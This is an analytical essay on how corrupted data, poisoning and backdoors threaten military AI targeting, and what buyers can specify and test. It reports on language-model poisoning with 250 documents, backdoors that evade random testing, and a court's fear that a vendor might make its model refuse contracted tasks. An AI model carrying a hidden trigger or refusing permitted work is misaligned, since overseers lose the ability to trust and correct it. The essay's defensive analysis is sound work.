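Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which contained 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If the average document had 1,000 tokens, there were 260 million documents. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have only about a 9% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. A supplier could keep a promise that 99.99% of the documents are clean and still deliver 26,000 poisoned ones.

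Gibberish is much easier to notice than a wrong target. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues didn't show that such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product. The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to a drone's image classifier, which learns from a smaller, more closely controlled dataset. The warning against judging safety by the percentage of clean data probably still applies.

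### Patterns that fool a classifier

An opponent who can't reach the training data can still alter what the camera sees. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks gives examples that fooled software but would hardly fool a person. An image classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane. These examples date from 2018 or earlier. They show that the weakness extends to physical objects, but not how often a current military classifier would make such a mistake from three kilometres away in haze.

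Danks expects opponents to make the effort, particularly in territory they control, where they can arrange what the cameras record. He recommends keeping a person in or on the loop, because people easily recognise a turtle with odd markings. This doesn't help when software filters the data first. If the drone sends back only the pictures its classifier flags, the operator never sees the launchers that a poisoned classifier misses. Some sensors may discard the original picture, so nobody can check it later.

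The machine can also compare the label with a physical measurement. An object that spans 4 thousandths of a radian at a distance of 3,000 metres is about 12 metres long, regardless of what is painted on it. If the launcher is 9 metres long, a simple program can reject the label "launcher" for a 12-metre bus, provided the angle and distance measurements are sound. An inflatable launcher of the right size would pass this check, but it might not have a warm engine, so a heat sensor could catch it.

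### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Some defences reduce the effect of a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible, even without access to the model's code or weights, for tasks whose correct answers have the right mathematical structure.

Structure helps, for example, when the correct answers always satisfy *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random *r*, asks the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question is random by itself, so a false answer that the attacker planted at *x* is very unlikely to come up. If the model is wrong on 1% of random questions, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result lowers the risk further.

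Some of the drone's coordinate arithmetic has roughly this structure, but the task of telling a launcher from a bus doesn't, because adding two photographs together doesn't produce a photograph with a predictable label.

One defense discussed in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to an image before the classifier processes it, which may spoil a trigger that depends on small changes. The defender needs to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. Enough noise to stop a strong trigger might also make the classifier useless on ordinary images. Retraining the model a little isn't reliable either, because the paper's first kind of backdoor can survive it.

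### Who notices what

The table gives the most likely answer for each kind of corruption. These answers are based mainly on how the checks work, because none of the experiments described so far gave people and machines the same faults to find.

| Corruption | More likely to notice | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One failed or drifting sensor | Machine | Other sensors, preferably of a different kind |
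| File or update changed without permission | Machine | A digital signature whose key the attacker doesn't have |
| Sudden jump in the satellite position | Machine | A known limit on how fast the drone can move |
| Slow drift in the satellite position | Unclear | A comparison of the ground with a sound map |
| Pattern on the roof of a bus | Person | A clear picture and enough time to look |
| Convincing decoy | Often neither | A second kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor |
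| Old record of a site | Neither, from the record alone | A recent picture or another source |
| Coding error in every copy | Neither during the mission | Whether its effects are visible outside the system |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Neither until it has an effect | Afterwards, a person who can see that the label is wrong |
| Harmful update with the supplier's valid signature | Neither until it has an effect | A check that the supplier doesn't control |

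A direct trial could settle whether software or operators are better at detecting slow drift. Researchers could replay the same recorded flights to both, some with false positions that drift by 0.2, 0.5 or 1 metre a second and many with genuine positions. They would count detections and false alarms, and measure how far off course the drone was at each detection. Software that matches the camera picture to a map might well do better than operators who check only occasionally.

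For painted vehicles, a separate team could alter real buses and trucks without telling the developers how. The software and the operators would then judge the same pictures of them. If either made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, though only for the kinds of pattern tested.

Researchers could test inspectors by hiding backdoors in some models, but success would show only that the inspectors can find backdoors of those kinds. It couldn't clear a model from an untrusted supplier, which might contain a different kind. Even for ordinary faults, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10 million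 runs would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

The alternative is to check how the supplier trained the model. The 2022 paper suggests that the supplier could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer provides. This would take considerably more computation than training alone. The method suits a customer who knows how to train the model and only needs computing power. A customer who relies on the supplier's expertise, as a defence ministry often would, is much harder to protect.

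## What a buyer can specify and test before fielding

A defence ministry that can't check how a supplier trained a model can still decide what to accept and pay for. To do that, it has to express its choice about who decides as behaviour that testers can measure. "When the operator presses stop, the weapon release loses power within one second, in 300 attempts out of 300" is much less open to dispute than "The operator keeps control". A drone could appear to satisfy the second requirement whether its stop button took two seconds or two minutes to work.

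Requirements for corrupted data can follow the same pattern. The buyer names a fault for testers to create, describes how the drone should respond, and sets a numerical threshold for passing.

### Three requirements for the drone

These figures are invented, but they fit the example directive, which forbids the drone from attacking within 300 metres of a listed school or hospital.

For false position data, a fixed limit in seconds would work badly, because the harm depends on how fast the spoofer moves the drone's reported position. Sixty seconds allows an error of 30 metres at half a metre a second, but 1,200 metres at 20 metres a second. The buyer could instead cap the error at 200 metres. If the reported position drifts at *v* metres a second, the maximum time to detect it is then

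*t* = 200 / *v* seconds.

The drone must lock its weapon by the time spoofing has shifted its estimated position by 200 metres, which takes 400 seconds at a drift of 0.5 metres a second, 100 seconds at 2 and 10 seconds at 20. For a sudden jump in position, the limit might be 2 seconds. The drone passes if it locks in time on all 300 spoofed flights and locks needlessly on no more than 5 of 300 flights with genuine signals. Without the second condition, a drone that never unlocked its weapon would pass. Testers could run most of these flights on a bench by feeding recorded signals into the real flight computer.

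The drone's own position estimate can wander as fast as the slowest drift, so a supplier would probably have to add a camera and match its images of the ground to a map. The buyer only needs to specify the result.

The next requirement covers disagreement between position sources. Suppose the supplier declares a margin of error for the satellite receiver, the camera match and the drone's own estimate. If any two differ by more than their margins allow, the drone must lock its weapon within a second, show the operator which sources disagree, and stay locked until a person has confirmed the position from outside the drone. It must not follow the majority, since an enemy may have corrupted two of the three. Testers falsify each source alone, then each pair so that both give the same wrong position, and run 50 trials of each of the six cases. The drone passes if it never releases its dummy weapon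 and never unlocks by itself when the false signal stops. A supplier could avoid false alarms by declaring very wide margins, but the drone would then detect slow drift too late and fail the first requirement.

Comparing the three sources cannot reveal an error they all share, so the operator needs a display with an independent source. Before the operator can approve an attack, the screen must show a picture of the site that is no more than 48 hours old and comes from outside the drone and its mission file. Testers first corrupt everything the drone sends and check that the outside picture does not change. Then they give 80 operators one false target each, without warning, during an ordinary exercise. The display passes if at least 71 operators reject the false target and if operators reject no more than 10% of genuine targets. If operators caught only 80% of false targets on average, about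 3% of such tests would still produce 71 or more rejections by chance.

This standard is demanding, given that the volunteers in the Duke experiment recognised 78% of attacks with a warning each time. A supplier may also reasonably object that it can't answer for operators whom the force chose and trained, so the two sides might share responsibility for the training. But if no display reaches the standard, the buyer has learned before paying that operator approval adds less protection than the plan assumed.

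### What 300 trials without a failure show

If a drone fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Testers can then find the failure rate that would produce a perfect run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Any higher failure rate would make the run without failures even less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below this figure.

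| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a drone failing once in 1,000 trials passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

As the last column shows, strict tests can reject systems that meet the standard. A drone that fails once in 1,000 trials easily meets a 1% limit on failures, but about a quarter of the time it would fail a test that requires 300 perfect trials. The buyer could allow one failure, but would then need about 475 trials to support the same limit. The number of trials has to be fixed beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the supplier can keep adding trials after a failure until the results look good.

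The total can also make the drone look more reliable than it is. The 300 disagreement trials include only 50 of each case, and 50 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. A buyer who wants a 1% limit for every case needs 1,800 trials in total.

None of this bounds the rate of failures that an opponent causes deliberately. The trials bound the average failure rate across the situations testers create, which is the sum of *wᵢeᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the chance of failure in situation *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of trials with that situation. In war the shares change, and the enemy picks some of them. Suppose a backdoor responds to a marking that appears in one of every million test pictures. The chance that 300 trials include the marking is 0.03%, and with 30,000 trials it is still only about 3%. If the enemy paints the marking on every vehicle, the failure rate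 could be 100%.

Buyers can also pay two teams to attack the drone separately, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, including 4 of the same ones. The second team found 40% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 8 / 0.4, or 20, in total. Together the teams found 14, so about 6 remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For security flaws the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones and a good backdoor is designed to be hard to find. A high estimate can therefore be a strong reason to reject a drone, but a low one is only a weak reason to accept it.

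The buyer can test more reliably where it can describe everything the enemy might do. Drift speed is one number, so testers can search for the speed at which the drone does worst and run the 300 trials there. They can't search the same way for the worst pattern on the roof of a bus, because nobody can list all the patterns that might go there.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

American buyers can start from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision for leaving this as unclear as it was in 2012. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking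 Defense (2023). Flexible wording has some merit, since it has to cover both a ship's gun with under three seconds to spare and a drone with several minutes. But a tester can't measure "appropriate", so someone has to supply the numbers for each weapon.

The definition of failure is more helpful, because it covers cyberattacks, spoofing and supply-chain infiltration as well as accidents. A supplier whose contract used this definition couldn't excuse a wrong attack by saying an enemy caused it. The directive also says that minimising failure means reducing it to acceptable levels, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This rules out the very cautious approach of a commander who compares only the worst outcomes.

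The directive requires realistic tests of weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", including repeated tests of the weapons' cyber defences. The armed services must design AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", but the directive doesn't specify a percentage. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the numbers may exist elsewhere.

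Two of the directive's safeguards depend on data that an enemy can corrupt. A weapon that can't keep its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator, but a spoofed drone calculates that it is inside the area when it is outside. The operator's screen must also give "transparent feedback on system status". The directive does not require data from a source outside the weapon, so a screen that shows the receiver's false position could meet this requirement.

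Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that test plans cover possible enemy action. At the second, they check that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. That monitoring could catch the old record of the school if it covers the age of the mission file.

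| System | Needs senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| The same drone with an added mode in which it selects targets | Yes |
| Drone that hunts launchers while an operator watches | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed ship against missiles | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No, the directive doesn't apply |

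The weapons in the table that are exempt from the review still have to pass the tests. Some exemptions depend on what the military intends a weapon to do, which can be narrower than what it is able to do. Tan notes that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, with only policy limiting their use. A poisoned classifier or a forged approval might cause such a weapon to act outside that policy.

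A modified weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures its designers expect have changed substantially. If the enemy changes its methods but the weapon stays the same, the force has to rely on monitoring to notice the change. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

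### An overdue update, and Britain's version

The White House ordered an updated directive by 3 September 2026. No revised text was public by 2 December, so it isn't clear what changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it. According to NDTV, the newest publicly available edition of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine in June was from 2018.

The presidential memorandum calls for fewer barriers to rapid deployment and for "rigorous" security testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. This is stricter than passing tests in expected conditions, but the definition does not include a numerical performance level. The memorandum also asked defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days (by 3 October).

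Gallego raised the danger that an adversary has a reason to manipulate a "hastily fielded" system into causing a friendly-fire incident, because such an incident could lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace. Shorter testing would increase that danger. His questions covered both weapons and software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating such software as part of a weapon system. This change could bring a system like Maven under the directive's testing rules, and would be more relevant to the Minab strike than any change to the rules for drones.

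JSP 936, Britain's November 2024 rules on dependable AI in defence, requires "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, a wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles, which its members revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. A system with a human on the loop could probably satisfy a requirement for either "oversight" or "judgment", even though "oversight" might suggest watching and "judgment" deciding. As The Cove quotes them, none of these phrases specifies how quickly the operator must be able to stop a drone or what the operator must be able to see. British buyers would need to write the same kind of measurable requirements as American ones.

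### What auditors have found

In the best-known audit of weapon cybersecurity, published in 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined, often with simple tools. Some of the officials responsible believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. Results are harder to dismiss when the contract includes an agreed pass condition. The audit is too old to show how secure today's weapons are.

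A newer GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, looked at how teams follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 projects, out of more than 300, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the guidelines encourage such monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, though a careful team should find some.

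Ten answers can't represent 300 projects well. Even if the GAO had chosen the projects at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage. The finding about staff doesn't depend on a sample. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

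The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the directive relies on it to set the standards for those tests and judge whether weapons have met them. With a third of the money, the office would have to examine fewer weapons, run fewer trials or rely more on tests by others.

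Auditors see speed and testing as compatible. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policies so that troops could get weapons faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver on time and within budget, and suggests that requiring mature technologies could help it deliver rapidly. If a programme discovers late that its drone can't detect spoofing, it has to redesign the drone, which takes longer than testing the receiver early.

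### More safeguards or shorter reviews

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and define what human judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system and intervene or end its action. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for its controllers, and a record of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

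The repository may be the most useful of these for problems with corrupted data, because it would include the near misses that accident reports leave out. Manual control is no help once an enemy jams the radio, so a buyer would still have to specify a fallback. A separate component should keep the records.

The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and isn't trying to hold these weapons back. The proposals have some support in both parties, since the Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats.

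In a memo signed on 28 September about weapons that shoot down drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests show low or manageable risk, approvers will let operators use a system while the longer-term paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov. A corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

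The case for this is strongest at a base that drones are already flying over. Suppose a review takes *d* days, and each day there is a chance *r* of an attack that the new weapon would have stopped, at a loss of *L*. The review finds a serious flaw with probability *p* and so prevents a harm of *F*. Finishing the review first is worthwhile if

*p* × *F* > *d* × *r* × *L*.

With *r* = 0.01 and *L* = 100, a 60-day review adds an expected loss of 60. If *p* = 0.05 and *F* = 500, it prevents an expected loss of only 25, so the base should use the weapon at once. A 10-day review adds an expected loss of 10 and prevents 12.5 even if rushing makes it find only half as many flaws, so it is worth completing. Shortening a review can therefore make it easier to justify if it still finds enough of the flaws.

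Both *p* and *F* may be much higher for a weapon that an enemy wants to corrupt. Sharing old test results is also riskier for such a weapon. If an enemy develops a new way to make a friendly aircraft look like a hostile drone, the weapon itself hasn't changed, and a service may disagree with its superiors about whether this counts as a "material change". An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, whereas an interim approval allows some documents to follow later. Officials may learn that it is safer for them to approve, just as an officer who expects blame only for contradicting the computer may learn to agree with it.

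The memo covers counter-drone systems, not the drone that hunts launchers, and does not change the rules for their operational use. It does not authorise compromises to public safety, according to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth counts a purchase as a success only once operators can use the system lawfully and safely.

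Autonomous weapons in general are under similar pressure for speed. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by October 2027. The two officials preparing it wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat pits a system against a real enemy trying to defeat it, which a test range can't do. But an enemy may save its best method for a more important battle, and hit counts from combat have the same weakness as those from Ukraine unless somebody checks what each drone struck.

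The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command and give it authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That might make the tests faster and more relevant, but it would also put the people whose job is to spread these weapons in charge of finding reasons to reject them. In October only the Senate's version of the bill contained this provision, and LawAI says negotiations on the wider bill are under way. As of 30 November, the Pentagon still planned to discuss the new command's powers with Congress by the end of the year. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The counter-drone memo is already in force, but on this evidence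 the committee's safeguards are still a proposal.

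## Who controls the software after delivery

Reviews and trials before fielding approve one version of the drone, and the force probably won't fly that version for long. Suppliers patch the code, retrain the classifier and replace parts, while intelligence staff load new lists of targets and protected sites. Any of these changes can affect who in effect decides on an attack, even if the rules still require an operator to approve it.

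A retrained classifier that recognises more vehicles might propose 90 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the operator's time for each from two minutes to 40 seconds. On a drone with a human on the loop, a radio patch that lengthens the wait before the fallback from one minute to ten adds nine minutes in which nobody can stop an attack. A new mission file that omits a school removes a limit the commander was relying on, and a replacement camera with a slightly different lens can shift every set of coordinates.

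### One update from supplier to aircraft

Suppose an enemy starts hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, and the supplier retrains the classifier on 5,000 pictures of it. An attacker or a mistake could corrupt the update at any stage on its way to the aircraft.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling pictures | The enemy puts out decoys for the supplier to photograph, or someone mislabels pictures on purpose | A record of who took and labelled each picture, and a second person who relabels a sample |
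| Training | Someone alters the model's parameters, or the supplier starts from a corrupted public model | A record of the starting model, data and settings, and a repeat of the training elsewhere |
| Building the file | A compromised compiler or borrowed component adds hidden code | A list of components, and a second build on separate computers |
| Sending it to the force | Someone swaps the file or steals the supplier's key | Signatures from both the supplier and the force |
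| Acceptance | The new version recognises netting but mistakes more buses for launchers | Regression tests, which check that the update has not broken what worked before |
| First flights | A fault appears only in real weather or on real hardware | Staged release to a few drones |
| Loading at the base | An infected maintenance laptop installs something else | The drone itself checks the signatures and version number |
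| Later use | The force discovers a fault after all | A way back to the previous version |

The supplier's computer reduces the update file to a short number, called a hash, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one bit. It signs the hash with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. A poisoned model would still pass this check if the supplier signed it without knowing it was poisoned. If the supplier's signature is enough, the supplier can also change the software even when the contract forbids it. The force can therefore hold a second key and sign updates only after running its own tests. If the drone rejects any file without both signatures, neither the supplier nor a thief with one key can change its software alone.

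The records speed up the response to an attack, but they don't prevent one. If the force learns that a contractor mislabelled pictures in March, it can look up which versions used them and which drones carry those versions.

Regression tests need to compare the old and new versions picture by picture. If the old classifier gets 9,600 of 10,000 stored pictures right and the new one gets 9,700, the new one may have corrected 250 mistakes and made 150 others. If 40 of those new mistakes are buses labelled as launchers, the force should reject the new version. The force also has to keep these pictures from the supplier, which could otherwise train the classifier on them.

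For a staged release, the force might load the update on 4 of its 40 drones and fly each ten times. A fault that occurs on 5% of flights would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of appearing at least once in those 40 flights, but a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights would have only a 4% chance. An attacker with a backdoor would wait to use it until all 40 drones had the update. Meanwhile, the other 36 drones would keep missing launchers under the new netting until they were updated.

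A drone can quickly return to the previous software version if it keeps that version in memory. But an attacker could use this feature to return the fleet to a version with a known security flaw, so a drone should go back only on a new signed order. The force should also test the older version with the current mission files, which that version may not be able to read.

### The Pentagon's new software instruction

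Many of these checks appear in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The instruction took effect on 8 September and covers software embedded in equipment, office programs and cloud services. One of its principles is to treat software as "an evolving system that is never done".

The department's organisations must keep a list of components for all this software. They must also produce a verifiable history of where the software came from and how it was built, along with a cryptographic chain of custody. Their security requirements must address rollback and recovery. Suppliers must report critical vulnerabilities by a deadline set by the department's chief information officer. Automated tests can supply part of the evidence, but independent government teams must still attack the software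 periodically.

AI-written code counts as "unverified input". It goes through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this as a sign that staff could face consequences if things go badly. The review also covers AI-written tests, which is sensible because a model that misunderstands a requirement may write both a faulty patch and a test that the patch passes. But the instruction doesn't require a different model or person to write the test.

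Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This requirement clearly covers an AI coding assistant, but it may not cover the 5,000 pictures the supplier used to train the drone's classifier, because training a model is not generating software in the ordinary sense. A buyer who wants a record of those pictures should ask for it in the contract.

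The instruction doesn't define "safety-critical". A change to the autopilot surely qualifies, but a team might not count a change to the order in which targets appear on the operator's screen, even though it could affect which ones the operator has time to check. The instruction doesn't list Directive 3000.09 among its references, so it doesn't help a team decide when an update to an approved weapon requires a new senior review. It also doesn't require staged release. Prototype software is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use, and organisations can apply for exceptions to any of the rules.

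The instruction also calls for faster work, with decisions delegated "to the lowest practical level" and testing done continuously rather than as a final gate. Fast updates are useful against an enemy who changes methods every month, but they also give a compromised supplier more chances to reach the aircraft. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether the department's acquisition routes can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing.

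### What the contract lets a buyer do

A force can run these checks only if its contract gives it the necessary files and permissions. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended requiring source code as a deliverable on all purpose-built software and training staff to extend it. With the source code, the force could find and fix the fault that stops the protected-site check after a thousand entries, rather than having to wait for the supplier.

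Source code is much less useful for the classifier, because the classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters. If the force has the parameters, it can keep a version unchanged and test it on its own computers. To retrain the classifier properly, the force also needs the training data, the supplier's training method and people who know how to use them.

Permission to change a file depends on data rights, and access to the file does not grant it. In American defence contracts, "unlimited rights" let the government use, alter and share software for any purpose. "Government purpose rights" let it pass the software to another company, but only for government work. Under the September instruction, teams should by default make code reusable across the department, preferably with unlimited rights and otherwise with government purpose rights. They also need "sufficient" rights to operate, maintain,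 modify and secure the software over the long term, but the instruction doesn't specify which rights are sufficient.

An invented example shows how much these rights could matter. Suppose the enemy starts painting buses in a way that fools the classifier, the fleet flies 20 missions a day, and each mission has a 1% chance of a wrong attack on such a bus. If only the supplier can retrain the classifier and it takes 60 days, the expected number of wrong attacks is 60 × 20 × 0.01, or 12. If the force or a rival company can do it in 10 days, the number falls to 2. Grounding the drones would prevent all of these attacks, but the force would have no drones until the classifier was retrained.

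A supplier with remote access might fix the problem even faster, but anyone who stole the supplier's password could reach the drones too. A contract could instead require the supplier to hand over each update for the force to test, sign and load. If the supplier has to connect directly, the force could open the connection for a set task when no drone is flying, record everything and close it afterwards.

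The force can also require a standard interface between the classifier and the rest of the drone, so that another company's model can replace the first. This would make the force less dependent on the supplier, though the replacement would need the full set of trials.

### Repair rights in the 2027 defence bill

In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act with an amendment by Representative Pat Harrigan. The amendment would ensure that the Pentagon can get critical technical data to maintain and repair equipment without depending on what his office calls "contractor monopolies", according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

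*Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes a dispute between the services, which want to fix their own equipment, and industry, which fears losing revenue and control of its intellectual property. A unit that could realign the drone's slipped camera mount at base wouldn't have to choose between waiting for the supplier and flying with wrong coordinates. Supporters of the right to repair also complain about prices. *'Right to repair' bill could free contractors' grip on military* (Goodlede, 2026), summarising another outlet's report, mentions charges of $47,000 for $15 repairs but doesn't identify the parts.

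Companies are also reasonably concerned that the government could pass their designs to rivals. A firm that spent its own money developing a better sensor may invest less next time if that can happen. *Right-to-Repair And Red Tape* (Sizemore, Smith and Felder, 2026), a podcast from a law firm that advises contractors, discusses this problem and whether the Pentagon already has the tools to repair its equipment. If it does, it may need better contracts more than a new law, though better contracts wouldn't help much with equipment it has already bought without the necessary rights.

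Both the House and Senate versions contain repair provisions, but House committee chairman Mike Rogers doubts that major reforms will survive the negotiations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The talks were still under way in November. Democrats won both chambers that month and take over the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, the new Congress will have to start again.

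Even if the provisions pass, they may help more with cameras than with classifiers, because the summary of Harrigan's amendment refers to technical data for repairing equipment and doesn't mention source code, model parameters or training data.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what the buyer may do with working software. Such limits led to a 2026 court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility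 clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI can do things that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

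In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Also in February, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

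In public, the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limit than about what the military should do. Their wording may not have matched exactly, though. The on-the-loop drone, for example, has some human involvement, but Anthropic's ban might well have covered it.

Anthropic did not yield by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

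The department's first written risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after deployment. The government later backed away from this claim, and by August no one disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government version contains a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

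The government's remaining fear was about what Anthropic might put into its models. It argued that the company had become hostile and could not be trusted to ensure their integrity. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". She also accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

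Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still agreed that national security claims should not end judicial review.)

A federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Lin's case concerned a law that defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals case concerned a broader law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but read this law as turning "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might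 change Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department believed the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He cited the company's statement that it encodes restrictions into the model.

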